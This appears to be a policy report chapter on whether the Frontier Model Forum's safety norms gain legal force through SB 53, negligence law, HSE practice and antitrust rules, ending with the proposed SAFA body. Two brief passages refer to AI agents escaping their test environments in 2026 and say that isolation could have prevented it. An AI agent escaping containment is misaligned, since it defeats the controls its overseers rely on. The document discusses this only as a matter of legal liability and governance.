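Under both INPO and SFI, people from outside a company check what it does, a company that fails the checks loses something, and the organisation that runs the checks is separate from the industry's main lobbyist. The Forum has no such checks or penalties and is only partly separate from lobbying.

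None of these features guarantees good norms. The blood banks' association also inspected its members, but its standards did not require the test that patients needed. Peer pressure is not enough either. The National Commission cited research on the chemical industry's programme, which found that executives pressed laggards to improve at meetings, much as nuclear executives do, but that members cut pollution no faster than other companies.

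INPO and SFI also differ on the points that critics of the Forum usually raise first. INPO has an industry board and keeps its findings secret, while SFI has a mixed board. But INPO also had a regulator that could shut down its members' plants and an insurer that could charge them more, so its example doesn't show that outside directors are unnecessary. If the Forum copied INPO's board without a similar regulator and insurer, it might have the same weaknesses as the chemical association.

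Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most. Even if each of the table's six features is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the comparison bodies cover at most five. The industries also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as how fiercely their members compete and whether they share the consequences of an accident. INPO might have done just as well with public grades, or failed completely without the NRC, but the United States has only one nuclear industry, so neither possibility can be tested by comparison.

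## Do laws, regulators and courts treat the Forum's norms as good practice?

Laws, regulators and courts don't appear to treat the Forum's norms as good practice so far. California's law on frontier AI gives industry norms a role, but the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with it mentions the Forum only as a source of feedback on risks. No regulator or court is known to have accepted a Forum document as a measure of adequate care. Researchers cite the Forum's documents fairly often, but citation is a much weaker kind of approval.

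### California's best-practices clause

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The first is how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

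The statute doesn't define industry-consensus best practices or name anyone to decide what they are. This seems deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly described the law's requirements as ones companies can fill in as they establish best practices. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

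An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have created a Board of Frontier Models with the power to issue guidance and set auditing standards. The board could have considered whether a Forum document was good enough, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

California's legislators listed best practices separately from national and international standards, so they presumably meant something less formal. The Forum's documents are not standards of either kind, but they are an obvious candidate for best practices.

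The word "consensus" is more of an obstacle, because the Forum's six members are not the whole industry, and on many questions the developers have no consensus for a company to incorporate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that their frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests and how much margin they leave between a test result and a danger threshold. Some allow for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others go no further than pausing development.

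Developers agree most widely that they should have a framework at all. The Frontier Model Forum counted more than a dozen leading companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. In SB 53, the legislature declared that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice".

Anthropic, which supported the bill, had proposed a slightly different test. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* called for transparency standards to adapt as consensus best practices emerged "among industry, government," and others, while California's phrase mentions only industry. A Forum document that every developer accepted but regulators and academics rejected would fail Anthropic's test but might still pass California's.

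SB 53 could also make a Forum norm binding on a company indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. If a developer wrote in its framework that it would verify its safeguards against cyberattacks as the Forum's 2026 report recommends, it would have a legal duty to do so until it changed the framework. Within 30 days of a material change, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

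A developer that wrote only that it "considers industry best practices" would take on almost no duty, so the law gives companies a reason to cite the Forum vaguely or not at all.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic refer to the Forum

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework mentions the Forum once, in a passage on how the company identifies risks. OpenAI writes that it incorporates feedback, where appropriate, from academics, independent experts, government agencies and "industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum".

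In a different passage on standards, which doesn't mention the Forum, OpenAI names ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation), the risk management framework from NIST (the US standards agency), and a proposal by METR (the non-profit that tests AI models). It also says its approach draws on "industry best practices" but doesn't identify any. Some of these may well come from Forum documents, but an outsider can't tell which, and so can't check whether OpenAI follows them.

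The reference to METR is also awkward for the Forum, which says it played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks. OpenAI helped found the Forum but credits METR with the proposal behind its own approach.

OpenAI's biological threshold closely resembles the Forum's, but this is weak evidence of the Forum's influence because the Forum took its threshold from its members' frameworks.

SB 53 probably didn't prompt OpenAI to mention the Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already listed the Forum as a source of feedback in a November 2025 summary of OpenAI's risk process, before the law took effect. In August 2025, when OpenAI (2025) wanted California to leave safety reviews to others, it recommended two government-backed alternatives, the federal AI testing centre and the EU's code. The Forum doesn't test models, so it would have been a poor substitute for a state review in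 any case.

When Anthropic announced that it would sign the EU code, it wrote that "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum" play a critical role in establishing common safety practices and evaluation standards. "Third-party" is an odd description of a body that Anthropic co-founded and helps to fund and govern. A regulator who read only that announcement might think the practices came from someone independent of the company. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* more accurately lists the Forum among "standards and pre-standardization efforts", since the Forum's documents are best understood as material for later standards.

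### Choosing one's own yardstick

SB 53 lets each company choose the practices the public will judge it by. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that good governance requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, but the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". Before passing the bill, California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

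Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. The group accepts that these standards could draw on best practices that emerge from industry commitments, but it evidently wants a public agency to decide which practices are good enough.

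Supporters of SB 53 can reply that publication exposes weak choices. In its analysis, the Assembly committee argued that compulsory disclosure would prevent AI developers from concealing what they know, as tobacco companies did about smoking and cancer. Steptoe goes further, advising companies that if their frameworks fall short of global standards and industry best practices, they will have to report publicly how they fail to meet the law's criteria.

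That is probably too optimistic, because the statute requires a company to describe how it "approaches" incorporating best practices, and a company could do that in a sentence without admitting to any failure. Companies may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

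Publication does help when companies are specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) could compare developers because they had published their frameworks. If one company promised to test its models every three months and another every year, a legislator could ask the slower one to justify itself. Legislators can't usefully question a company about "industry best practices" that it doesn't name. California could help by requiring each company to list, by title, the documents it treats as industry-consensus best practice, and to explain where it departs from them. This would take the companies very little work, and it would show for the first time how far the Forum's members rely on its work.

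### New York, Illinois and Europe

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act could have made the Forum's norms more important. It required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, and courts often look at what other companies do when deciding what is reasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred that version to SB 53 because of these requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later version in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

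The final law is milder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and codes, describes RAISE and SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose basic measures for preventing catastrophic harm. New York legislators also removed a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, so a company only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators.

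Illinois kept that requirement in SB 315, passed in 2026. Outside evaluators could become more important to the Forum than legislators, because evaluators will need criteria. An evaluator with no official test for a biological safeguard might turn to the Forum's technical reports. If several evaluators did this and regulators accepted their work, the reports could come to be treated as good practice without any statute mentioning them. But where the Forum leaves a judgment to the developer, an evaluator would have to find a stricter test elsewhere or accept the developer's answer.

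CSIS found that the most demanding proposals had failed and that "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. This is a success for the companies. California and New York now require frontier AI frameworks, which developers invented and first adopted voluntarily, but neither state has adopted the Forum's recommendations for what the frameworks should contain.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as an obligation to meet and exceed best practice. On that reading, a Forum document could help show the minimum a signatory must do, but following it would not be enough.

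This is difficult for a company like OpenAI that uses one document for both jurisdictions. If the Forum reported that developers usually test a model's cyber abilities twice before release, a developer could describe two tests and cite that report in California, but in Europe it would need to explain what it did beyond the usual practice. Companies also gain less from a low industry norm under the EU's rule, because matching that norm wouldn't satisfy the code.

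### A regulator's test for industry guidance

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has a more developed method for deciding when industry guidance is good enough. British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the meaning of that phrase from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case in which the Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may leave out a precaution only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

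Doing that calculation from scratch for every hazard would take a lot of work, so inspectors use good practice as a shortcut. HSE expects companies to apply it as a minimum, and a company that prefers another method must show that the risk would be no greater. According to HSE's instructions to inspectors, where good practice fully covers a hazard, the company still has its legal duty but no longer needs to weigh the costs and risks explicitly. An AI developer would therefore benefit greatly from having the norms it follows recognised as good practice.

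Among the kinds of guidance used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), its Approved Codes of Practice have the strongest legal effect. If a company is prosecuted for breaking safety law and is proved not to have followed the relevant part of a code, the court will find it at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Other HSE guidance is usually optional, but a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply. Guidance from a trade federation has neither status automatically, but HSE may recognise it as good practice, so being a business league would not disqualify the Forum.

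HSE's conditions are a useful test of a Forum document, even though HSE doesn't regulate the release of frontier models. The table applies those conditions to the Forum's 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds.

| HSE's condition | The Forum's biosafety brief |
|---|---|
| Takes account of risks to individuals and society, and of costs and benefits | Partly meets it: the brief addresses a severe risk to society but specifies no safeguards whose costs anyone could weigh |
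| Considers whether the controls are feasible and how well they work | Does not meet it, for the same reason |
| Prefers removing a hazard to relying on procedures or protective equipment | Does not meet it: the brief leaves the choice of safeguards open |
| Defines its scope and when it applies | Largely meets it: the brief covers models that help people with little scientific training obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat |
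| Is specific enough to follow | Partly meets it: the threshold is in writing, but developers decide what "significantly" means, which baseline to use and what evidence is enough |

The brief does badly as a candidate for good practice mainly because HSE recognises standards for controlling risk, while the brief describes how to identify a dangerous model. A companion document that set out particular safeguards for models that reach the threshold would have a much better chance of recognition. HSE prefers removing hazards, so it might then favour keeping dangerous biological material out of a model's training data over relying on the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Forum's members might disagree, because removing the material could also make a model less useful to biologists.

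HSE also distinguishes good practice from "best practice", which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. The Forum often uses "best practice" to mean what companies currently do. A British inspector who read the phrase in HSE's sense could think that a company following a Forum document had done more than it had.

Even if a document passed all these tests, following it might not be enough. HSE warns that a company may need to go beyond good practice for hazards that could harm large numbers of people in a single event. In these cases, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that an accident is unlikely. It also tells inspectors that most guidance for onshore industries doesn't deal adequately with risks to the public, which are the main subject of the Forum's work.

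None of HSE's conditions concerns who paid for a document. An industry may write the first version because a regulator with no stake in the result then decides whether it is adequate. SB 53 also lets industry write the first version, but it does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether that version is adequate.

### Custom and negligence

A person harmed by an AI company might sue it for negligence. In the United States, the claimant generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Other companies' practices are evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but they don't settle the question.

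The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner of the tugs liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The case concerned the tugs' seaworthiness, but courts have since applied its reasoning to negligence in general.

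Hand later offered a formula for deciding when a precaution is necessary. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), he compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*.

When a precaution makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out, *P* is the reduction in probability. Suppose, hypothetically, that extra tests would cost a developer $20 million and reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The tests would prevent an expected loss of 0.005 × $10 billion, or $50 million, so a careful developer would run them even if no Forum document recommended them. If they reduced the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit would be $10 million, and the developer could reasonably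 skip them.

A court would rarely have such numbers for an AI disaster, because nobody knows the probabilities well enough. Judges and juries would therefore probably give more attention to what the industry recommends, and the Forum's documents would be among the first that lawyers on both sides looked for.

A claimant could use the Forum's documents to show that a company knew about a danger. A Forum member could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, since the Forum has published a threshold for that. The documents could also show that a safeguard was practical, because other companies were already using it. A claimant would have the strongest case if the company had ignored a firm recommendation, such as the Forum's statement that companies "must verify" their safeguards against cyberattacks.

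The company could respond that the Forum presents many of its practices as emerging, not prescribed. It could also argue that a *best* practice is, by definition, better than the ordinary care the law requires. Many of the Forum's recommendations are also too loose for a claimant to prove a breach.

A company that had followed a Forum document could cite that as evidence of due care. This would help its case, particularly if the document was specific and there was evidence that the practice worked. But a court could discount a norm that the defendant had helped to write and fund, much as New Jersey's highest court refused to defer to the blood banks' association.

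A lawsuit over the AI agents that escaped from their test environments in 2026 would be a good test of these arguments. Suppose a business sued the developer of an agent that had entered its systems. The developer could say that no industry norm at the time explained how to isolate a test environment, and the Forum's publications list would support that claim. But if the claimant proved that basic precautions could have prevented the escape, as security experts have suggested, it could answer this defence with *The T.J. Hooper*. The case would apply almost exactly, because isolated machines, like radios, were available whether or not the industry had agreed to use them.

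SB 53 gives claimants a little more help, because the legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding doesn't create a right to sue, but it would make it harder for a developer to argue that California expected it only to publish a framework.

There is no public sign that any court has relied on a Forum document. Until one does, a company can't know how much legal protection it gains by following the Forum's norms, or how much legal risk it takes by ignoring them.

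### Citations by outside experts

Outside researchers seem to cite the Forum's documents mostly for information, without believing that a company that follows them has done enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites three Forum documents, including the technical reports on mitigations and on risk thresholds. The 2025 evaluation of developers' frameworks also cites the report on thresholds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) cites the Forum as background but compares the companies' frameworks with formal risk management standards.

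These citations still have some value, because independent researchers could have used other sources, including the companies' own frameworks, and found the Forum's accounts useful enough to cite. But a regulator could not judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate from even a long list of such citations.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) offers more direct evidence in the Forum's favour. It scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House and found that Forum members "consistently score higher". It also notes that the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments.

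The Forum may have contributed to the higher scores, but the study can't show this. All six members were among the seven companies that first signed the promises, in July 2023 (the seventh was Inflection), so membership and early signing overlap almost completely. The study suggests that the first group may have scored higher because its business already suited the promises or because it had had longer to publish documents, although every company in the first two groups had had more than 15 months. The members also include some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford more safety staff. The study judged companies against the White House promises, so a high score doesn't mean that the researchers accepted a Forum norm as a measure of care.

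Government bodies have dealt with the Forum mainly as a contributor. The American standards agency NIST has received its comments and let it present at a workshop. Neither NIST nor the British government's AI Security Institute appears to have adopted a Forum document as its own test of whether a developer is careful enough. NIST's AI testing centre also examines models itself. According to CSIS, it has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The centre therefore has its own evidence about these companies' models, including those of xAI, which is not a Forum member.

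The Forum's director, Meserole, has earned some personal recognition from scientists. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him as one of 14 steering committee members for an international report on AI safety, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The committee also includes people from Chinese universities and laboratories, which are not part of the Forum. But all the contributors took part as individuals, so Meserole's seat is not an endorsement of anything the Forum has published.

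## Could the companies give their shared norms force?

The companies could give their norms some force, but competition law limits how far they can go without a government's help. They can probably agree on how to test a model or rate a jailbreak, but they risk liability if they agree on when to release models, how fast to improve them or whom to shut out. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which might do more than the Forum. But the plan no longer includes the federal oversight the companies first wanted.

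### What rivals may agree on

American antitrust law rests mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, Section 1 of which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning that they condemn them without examining their effects. These are typically agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good.

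Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason because standards can help customers. If six companies test their models for hacking skills in the same way, a bank can compare the results, and each company still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. A norm becomes riskier for the companies when it makes one of those decisions for them, or when they punish outsiders. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud computing services, so an agreement to refuse computing power to any developer that ignored a norm could ruin a small company.

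A safety motive doesn't necessarily make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether the ban made buildings safer. It held that the rule of reason concerns only effects on competition, and that Congress had decided in favour of competition. An AI company could still defend a norm by arguing that it helps customers recognise safer models. It would have much more trouble arguing that competition itself is too dangerous, which is roughly the argument for an agreed slowdown.

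The table roughly estimates the antitrust risk of several agreements AI developers might make. A court's view would depend on the details of each agreement.

| Agreement between developers | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A common scale for rating jailbreaks | Low | Each company still decides what to fix and when |
| Warnings about attacks and jailbreaks | Low | They say little about a company's commercial plans |
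| Reports on what unreleased models can do | Moderate | Rivals might work out each other's launch plans |
| A minimum testing period before any release | Moderate to high | It delays products, though it might also make them better |
| A joint refusal to deal with developers that ignore a norm | High | It is a boycott |
| A limit on how fast models improve | High | It directly restricts what customers can buy |

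Most of the norms that would place the greatest burden on the companies, and for which outsiders most need an independent norm-setter, are in the lower half of the table.

### Boilers and electrical conduit

Even an ordinary safety standard can lead to liability if a company uses it against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the standard was a boiler code that most American states had adopted as law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small rival, began selling one that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel.

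A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the engineers' subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues had the company ask the society whether a device with a delay was acceptable. The subcommittee's chairman, who had helped them word the question, drafted the society's reply, which wrongly implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the letter to customers.

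The society argued that it had never approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Supreme Court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three, because its volunteers had appeared to speak for it. The Forum faces a similar risk, since experts from the member firms do much of its work. If one of them used a Forum document to discredit a rival's product, the Forum might have to pay damages.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the code to allow it. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, joined with other steel companies to recruit 230 people to the association that wrote the code. The recruits voted against the plastic conduit proposal at the association's 1980 annual meeting, and it lost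 by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled.

Allied Tube claimed the protection that American law gives to people who lobby the government, since governments would adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was private and many of its members had an economic interest in the result. The steel companies still lost, even though they had broken none of the association's rules.

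The Forum's member firms hold every seat on its board, so they would not need to pack a meeting to adopt a norm. A norm against publishing the weights of powerful models, for example, could be sound advice because nobody can recall published weights, but it would also hurt competitors whose business depends on open models. In *Allied Tube*, the Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgment and the procedure prevents members with an economic interest from biasing the result. A court would therefore probably ask what evidence the Forum had and whether developers of open models had been able to respond to it.

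Fair procedures can also bring legal protection under the 2004 statute on standards organisations. Courts must judge these organisations under the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can avoid triple damages. But the Forum probably doesn't qualify, because it lacks the open and balanced procedures required. The statute also doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards organisation. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, has asked federal agencies to confirm favourable treatment for joint work on safety standards if it remains "open and nondiscriminatory". The Forum would have difficulty meeting that condition too.

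### The Forum's information-sharing agreement

The agreement the member firms signed in March 2025 mostly covers information that is safer to share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives examples of what the companies exchange. Vulnerabilities include "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. Threats include the identities of likely attackers and the methods they use. Capabilities of concern include offensive hacking, a model's ability to act on its own, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Prices, release dates and development plans are not among the examples.

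If Microsoft warns Google about a new jailbreak, Google learns how to protect its own model but very little about Microsoft's business. Reports on capabilities are more commercially sensitive. Suppose Anthropic told OpenAI that an unreleased model could carry out a cyberattack without human help. OpenAI would learn about the danger, but it would also learn that Anthropic might be about to overtake it, and could change its own launch date in response. The companies could reduce this risk by having the Forum's staff pass on the danger without naming the model or its developer. It is unclear whether they do, because the text of the agreement doesn't appear to be public.

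Congress has exempted the sharing of cybersecurity information from antitrust law, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, suggests using that exemption as a model for AI safety. Much of what the Forum's members exchange about attacks resembles ordinary cybersecurity information. But the existing exemption probably wouldn't cover a finding that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, because that doesn't resemble ordinary cybersecurity information.

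Forum members can tell one another how to recognise a customer who is copying their models through adversarial distillation. Agreeing to cut off the same customers could be riskier, because it could look like a boycott. This may be why Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that members had not discussed countermeasures.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their models. Three of the four companies belong to the Forum, which is not a defendant.

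The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, began with an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that Amodei called for "industry-wide coordination" to limit the rate of progress, and thought it would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Within about an hour, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, also expressed support that day. The plaintiffs describe this as an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

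The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They do not accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns.

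The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They object only to rivals agreeing among themselves to hold back.

Their theory of harm is that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition. Suppose a slowdown makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less each month. Ten million subscribers would lose $240 million a year, and triple damages would bring that to $720 million. These numbers are invented, but liability on that scale could lead a company's lawyers to object to a safety norm that its engineers support.

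The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove this harm. They concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected the products on sale, though they argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives. They must also prove an agreement. Four executives who publicly endorse the same general idea haven't necessarily made one, especially if nobody has specified how much slower to go or for how long. The weeks of private work could be better evidence, but the companies may have spent them discussing tests and standards, which would be much easier to defend.

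The companies' answers were due in mid-October, and the court has scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. No ruling was public by early December, so it is still unclear how a judge will respond to the theory. If the court does not dismiss the case, the plaintiffs could demand records of the companies' meetings, possibly including some held at the Forum. The blood banks' private doubts about AIDS became public in much the same way.

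### A waiver or just guidance

Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem. In his essay, he suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" without having to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. The plaintiffs now cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. This could discourage other companies from asking for permission in public, which would be unfortunate because outsiders can judge an open request more easily than a private understanding.

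A waiver for conversations would let companies discuss a six-month pause without fear of liability for the discussion, but if they then agreed to pause, they would need protection for the agreement too.

Some in Congress were open to the idea. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discussed a separate proposal to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. But no exemption appears to have become law, and Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies.

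Federal officials were no more welcoming. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much more than Amodei's narrow waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse".

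*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes a more sympathetic case for changing the rules. It argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources, even when the public would clearly benefit. A company's lawyers might advise it to skip a meeting that no court would have found illegal.

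The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help. One warned of the "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another cited the *Professional Engineers* case and worried that officials would start weighing lost competition against safety without the authority or expertise to do so. A third thought a standards organisation might be able to address safety under existing law. The Chamber, a business lobby, didn't name the experts it quoted, so readers can't check whether any advise AI companies.

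Several of the experts recommended business review letters. To get one, a company or group describes a plan to the Department of Justice, which replies by saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Forum could ask for a letter about a minimum testing period, for example. The reply would clarify the government's position, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, as the four subscribers did.

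The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the Department of Justice and the FTC were also revising their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The 2000 version included a safe harbour for companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. ICLE wants the agencies to restore it, but the Forum's six members together almost certainly have more than 20% of the market for frontier models, so it wouldn't help them.

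The companies could write stricter norms without waiting for any of this. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room to work together on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. The Forum could publish evidence on how long thorough testing takes, and each member could then decide separately what to promise in its frontier AI framework, which California law would oblige it to follow. A company that went first would still risk losing customers to competitors that were slower to adopt the norms, and competition law makes it hard for the companies to remove that risk by agreement. But competition law explains only part of the Forum's silence on when to pause or how long to test, because advice that members are free to ignore is legally much safer than a binding deal.

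### From a federal plan to SAFA

The companies' other plan was to involve the government from the start. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-financed organisation that polices American stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

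Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan of this kind, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The plan later stalled. According to 李's article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, officials had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

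In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Wallstreetcn's summary of the report lists four tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
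- specifying how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises
- accrediting independent auditors.

All four would fill gaps in the Forum's work. For instance, the Forum has no rule on how quickly a member should disclose an incident, and it doesn't accredit the outside assessors it describes.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The federal AI testing centre already tests models, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. SAFA would also decide which models need evaluation. The organisers did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

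The candidates for senior jobs reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. A respected scientist or former official might help SAFA stand up to its sponsors, but only if the companies couldn't easily dismiss them.

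The largest gap in the plan is SAFA's powers. Stan's report on SAFA noted that nobody had set out how it would enforce its standards. It might name, fine or expel companies that broke them, or do nothing. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December, and no charter or list of members seems to be public.

### Why three Forum members want a second body

The reported reasons mostly concern the government. The companies wanted federal oversight and failed to get it, and the White House then told them to agree among themselves first. The escapes of AI agents during the summer made the matter more urgent. According to 李, the sponsors also want a body that can enforce standards more effectively than existing arrangements and take part directly in tests. None of the three companies seems to have explained publicly why it couldn't give these tasks to the Forum.

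One likely explanation is that Meta, which has a seat on the Forum's board and whose chief executive opposed the federal plan, might resist turning the Forum into a body that inspects its members. Three companies may also agree on stricter norms than six could, because they can leave out the least willing members. But this doesn't explain why Amazon and Microsoft aren't among the reported sponsors, since neither is known for opposing the federal plan. The three sponsors may simply have started with the companies they regard as their closest rivals.

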